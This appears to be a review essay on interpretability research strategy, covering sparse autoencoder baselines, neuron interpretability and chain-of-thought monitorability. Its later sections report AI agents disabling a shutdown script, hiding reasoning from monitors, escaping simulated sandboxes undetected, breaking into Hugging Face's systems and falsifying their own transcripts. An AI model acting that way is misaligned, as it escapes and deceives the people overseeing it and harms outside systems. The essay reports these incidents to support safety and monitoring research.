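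How researchers found a component can also affect how much a successful intervention shows. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study false answers when they came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about the person or thing in the question. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers about unfamiliar names or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Many directions could disturb a model's answers like this, so the effect alone would be weak evidence. Google DeepMind finds it more interesting because the search for the latents made no reference to refusing. A direction trained to produce refusals would have had the same effect almost by construction.

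### Understanding as an aim in itself

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by what it can do now. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's change of strategy, a commenter whom others call Richard argues that asking researchers for a plausible route to impact, preferably within ten years, steers them away from important science. His examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, especially before developing them. Richard later clarifies that he wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks the new strategy is more principled than much other safety research, but fears that it will drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

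Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The Google DeepMind team concedes that the most valuable insights may come from undirected exploration, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team expects researchers to do too much curiosity-driven work anyway, because they enjoy it. The practical disagreement is therefore about how many people should do each kind of work, and nobody in the exchange offers data on that. Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because people remember them for succeeding and nobody has counted the curious researchers who found nothing.

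The team's year of work on SAEs doesn't clearly support either side. It was basic research, but the researchers were trying to improve a metric that turned out to mean little. Richard could reasonably say that this is what happens when a field pursues scores, and the team could say that it needed a better task.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that fully understanding how neural networks work is still a viable goal. He points to circuits that are becoming simpler and more faithful to the network. He thinks understanding is most valuable when behaviour can't settle which of several hypotheses is true, such as whether a model is well behaved or only pretending to be.

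One reply to Gao's essay discusses what full understanding would consist of. If a person must be able to answer any question about the model, the goal looks unattainable, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. A weaker version would only require being able to answer any particular question given enough time. That version is easier to test, since other people can choose the questions after the explanation is finished. For instance, a researcher with a good account of refusals should be able to say what happens when someone alters a component she had not thought of altering.

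*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both essays and argues that each is partly right but incomplete. It agrees with Google DeepMind that progress depends on grounding research in actual behaviour and data.

### Losing the goal behind the task

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical, arguing that interpretability methods have drawbacks that black-box methods don't, and that if researchers judge both by the same scores, the work that scores well will survive whether or not it explains anything. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that fails in two ways. Nobody can trace which part of an activation vector led to a given phrase in the description, and the descriptions can include thoughts the model never had.

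The worry about selection is reasonable. Steering research already shows signs of the problem, since the methods that now match or beat prompting on AxBench explain less about the model than an SAE latent is supposed to. But the verdict on natural language autoencoders is too harsh. Although most of an auditor's attempts still failed, the autoencoders raised its success rate when it had no training data to search, which is when an auditor has the fewest alternatives.

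Google DeepMind acknowledges Goodhart's law, a related danger in which a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. Its example is a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements such as "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements but miss every lie by a model that plans more carefully. The team recommends regularly looking for ways in which a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and changing the task when that happens.

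The outcome used to test an explanation must not also be used to choose the intervention. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers could safely search for directions that made the model stop suspecting a test. If they had searched for directions that made it misbehave, they would have found some, and the resulting rate of misbehaviour would not have been evidence about the role of test awareness.

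Lindsey's team goes further and often starts without a task. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers began one project by asking what a chatbot's usual "Assistant" character is inside the model. They explored for a month or two before they found that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to correspond to this character. They asked only afterwards whether keeping activations high along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Choosing the test after the finding reduces the temptation to optimise for a score, but makes it easier to pick a test that suits the finding. Google DeepMind sees that as acceptable for exploratory work, and advises researchers without the team's privileged access to stop if they can't find a suitable test.

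### Neurons without a dictionary

SAEs' losses to simple baselines would count less against mechanistic explanation in general if SAEs were unnecessary. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. He helped write the 2020 article that made superposition the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

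The earlier case rested partly on InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no neurons that they could interpret in its last layer. He blames flaws in the design of its later layers, made worse by weak tools. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network keeps the same size and training data but adopts design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network had several neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main cause, the smaller versions should instead have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

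According to Cammarata, most language model neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings gained them by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron polysemantic. Other cases come from the tools used to study neurons. One tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that a neuron for the Titanic was often active just before the word "boat". The neuron seemed to have unrelated uses until someone noticed this.

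In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

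These numbers need a random control, as SAE latent labels do. Comparing them with results from a randomised Qwen model would show how much of the 90% comes from training. The idea of growth by association is also flexible, because people can link almost any two concepts once they have seen both. A stronger test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoot during training before looking for it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes a 2021 study in which a BERT neuron seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different dataset.

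There is also some evidence against Cammarata's view. When researchers removed gender from the job classifier, switching off neurons worked less well than switching off SAE latents, even though they had balanced labels to help them choose the neurons. But that model was very small, and his claims concern modern ones with up to trillions of parameters. If neurons in these models are as clear as he thinks, they provide another baseline that needs little compute, because anyone with the weights can use them without training a dictionary.

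### Will today's baselines stay strong?

Several simple methods have done well because models write out so much of their reasoning. Google DeepMind's researchers relied largely on Gemini's written reasoning to explain why it disabled a shutdown script. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

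The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. The researchers gave models maths problems without letting them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the written reasoning could therefore miss much longer stretches of thought than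 before. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request and don't show how often they conceal anything in ordinary use.

Another experiment tested monitors that see only a model's actions. The models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of all runs. The researchers tested an early version of the model with its safeguards switched off. A newer unnamed model escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required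 the most complicated actions.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components, with the long-term aim of understanding them completely. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Lindsey expects more of a model's thinking to happen without appearing in words, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. The team also needs to find out why Claude models have broken into real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

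Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from complete explanations, though Lindsey puts more emphasis on a growing need for internal methods. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

One incident shows both the strength and the weakness of the older method. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later said its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But Henry notes that the outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. The investigators found small successful edits in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and could not rule out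 better ones they had missed. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

The other baselines won't necessarily weaken along with written reasoning. Linear probes and difference-in-means don't need the model to write anything down, and prompting became better at steering models as they grew more capable. Internal methods can also become less reliable. Henry cites experiments in which researchers made a probe miss every case, though only when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

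A mechanistic method also doesn't improve when the baseline it is compared with gets weaker. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning drops from catching 90% of attacks to 50%. An SAE that catches 40% is still worse than the monitor, and one that catches 60% is still worse than a linear probe that catches 80%. Researchers can prepare for such a drop by running each comparison twice on every new model, with and without giving the text-based method the written reasoning.
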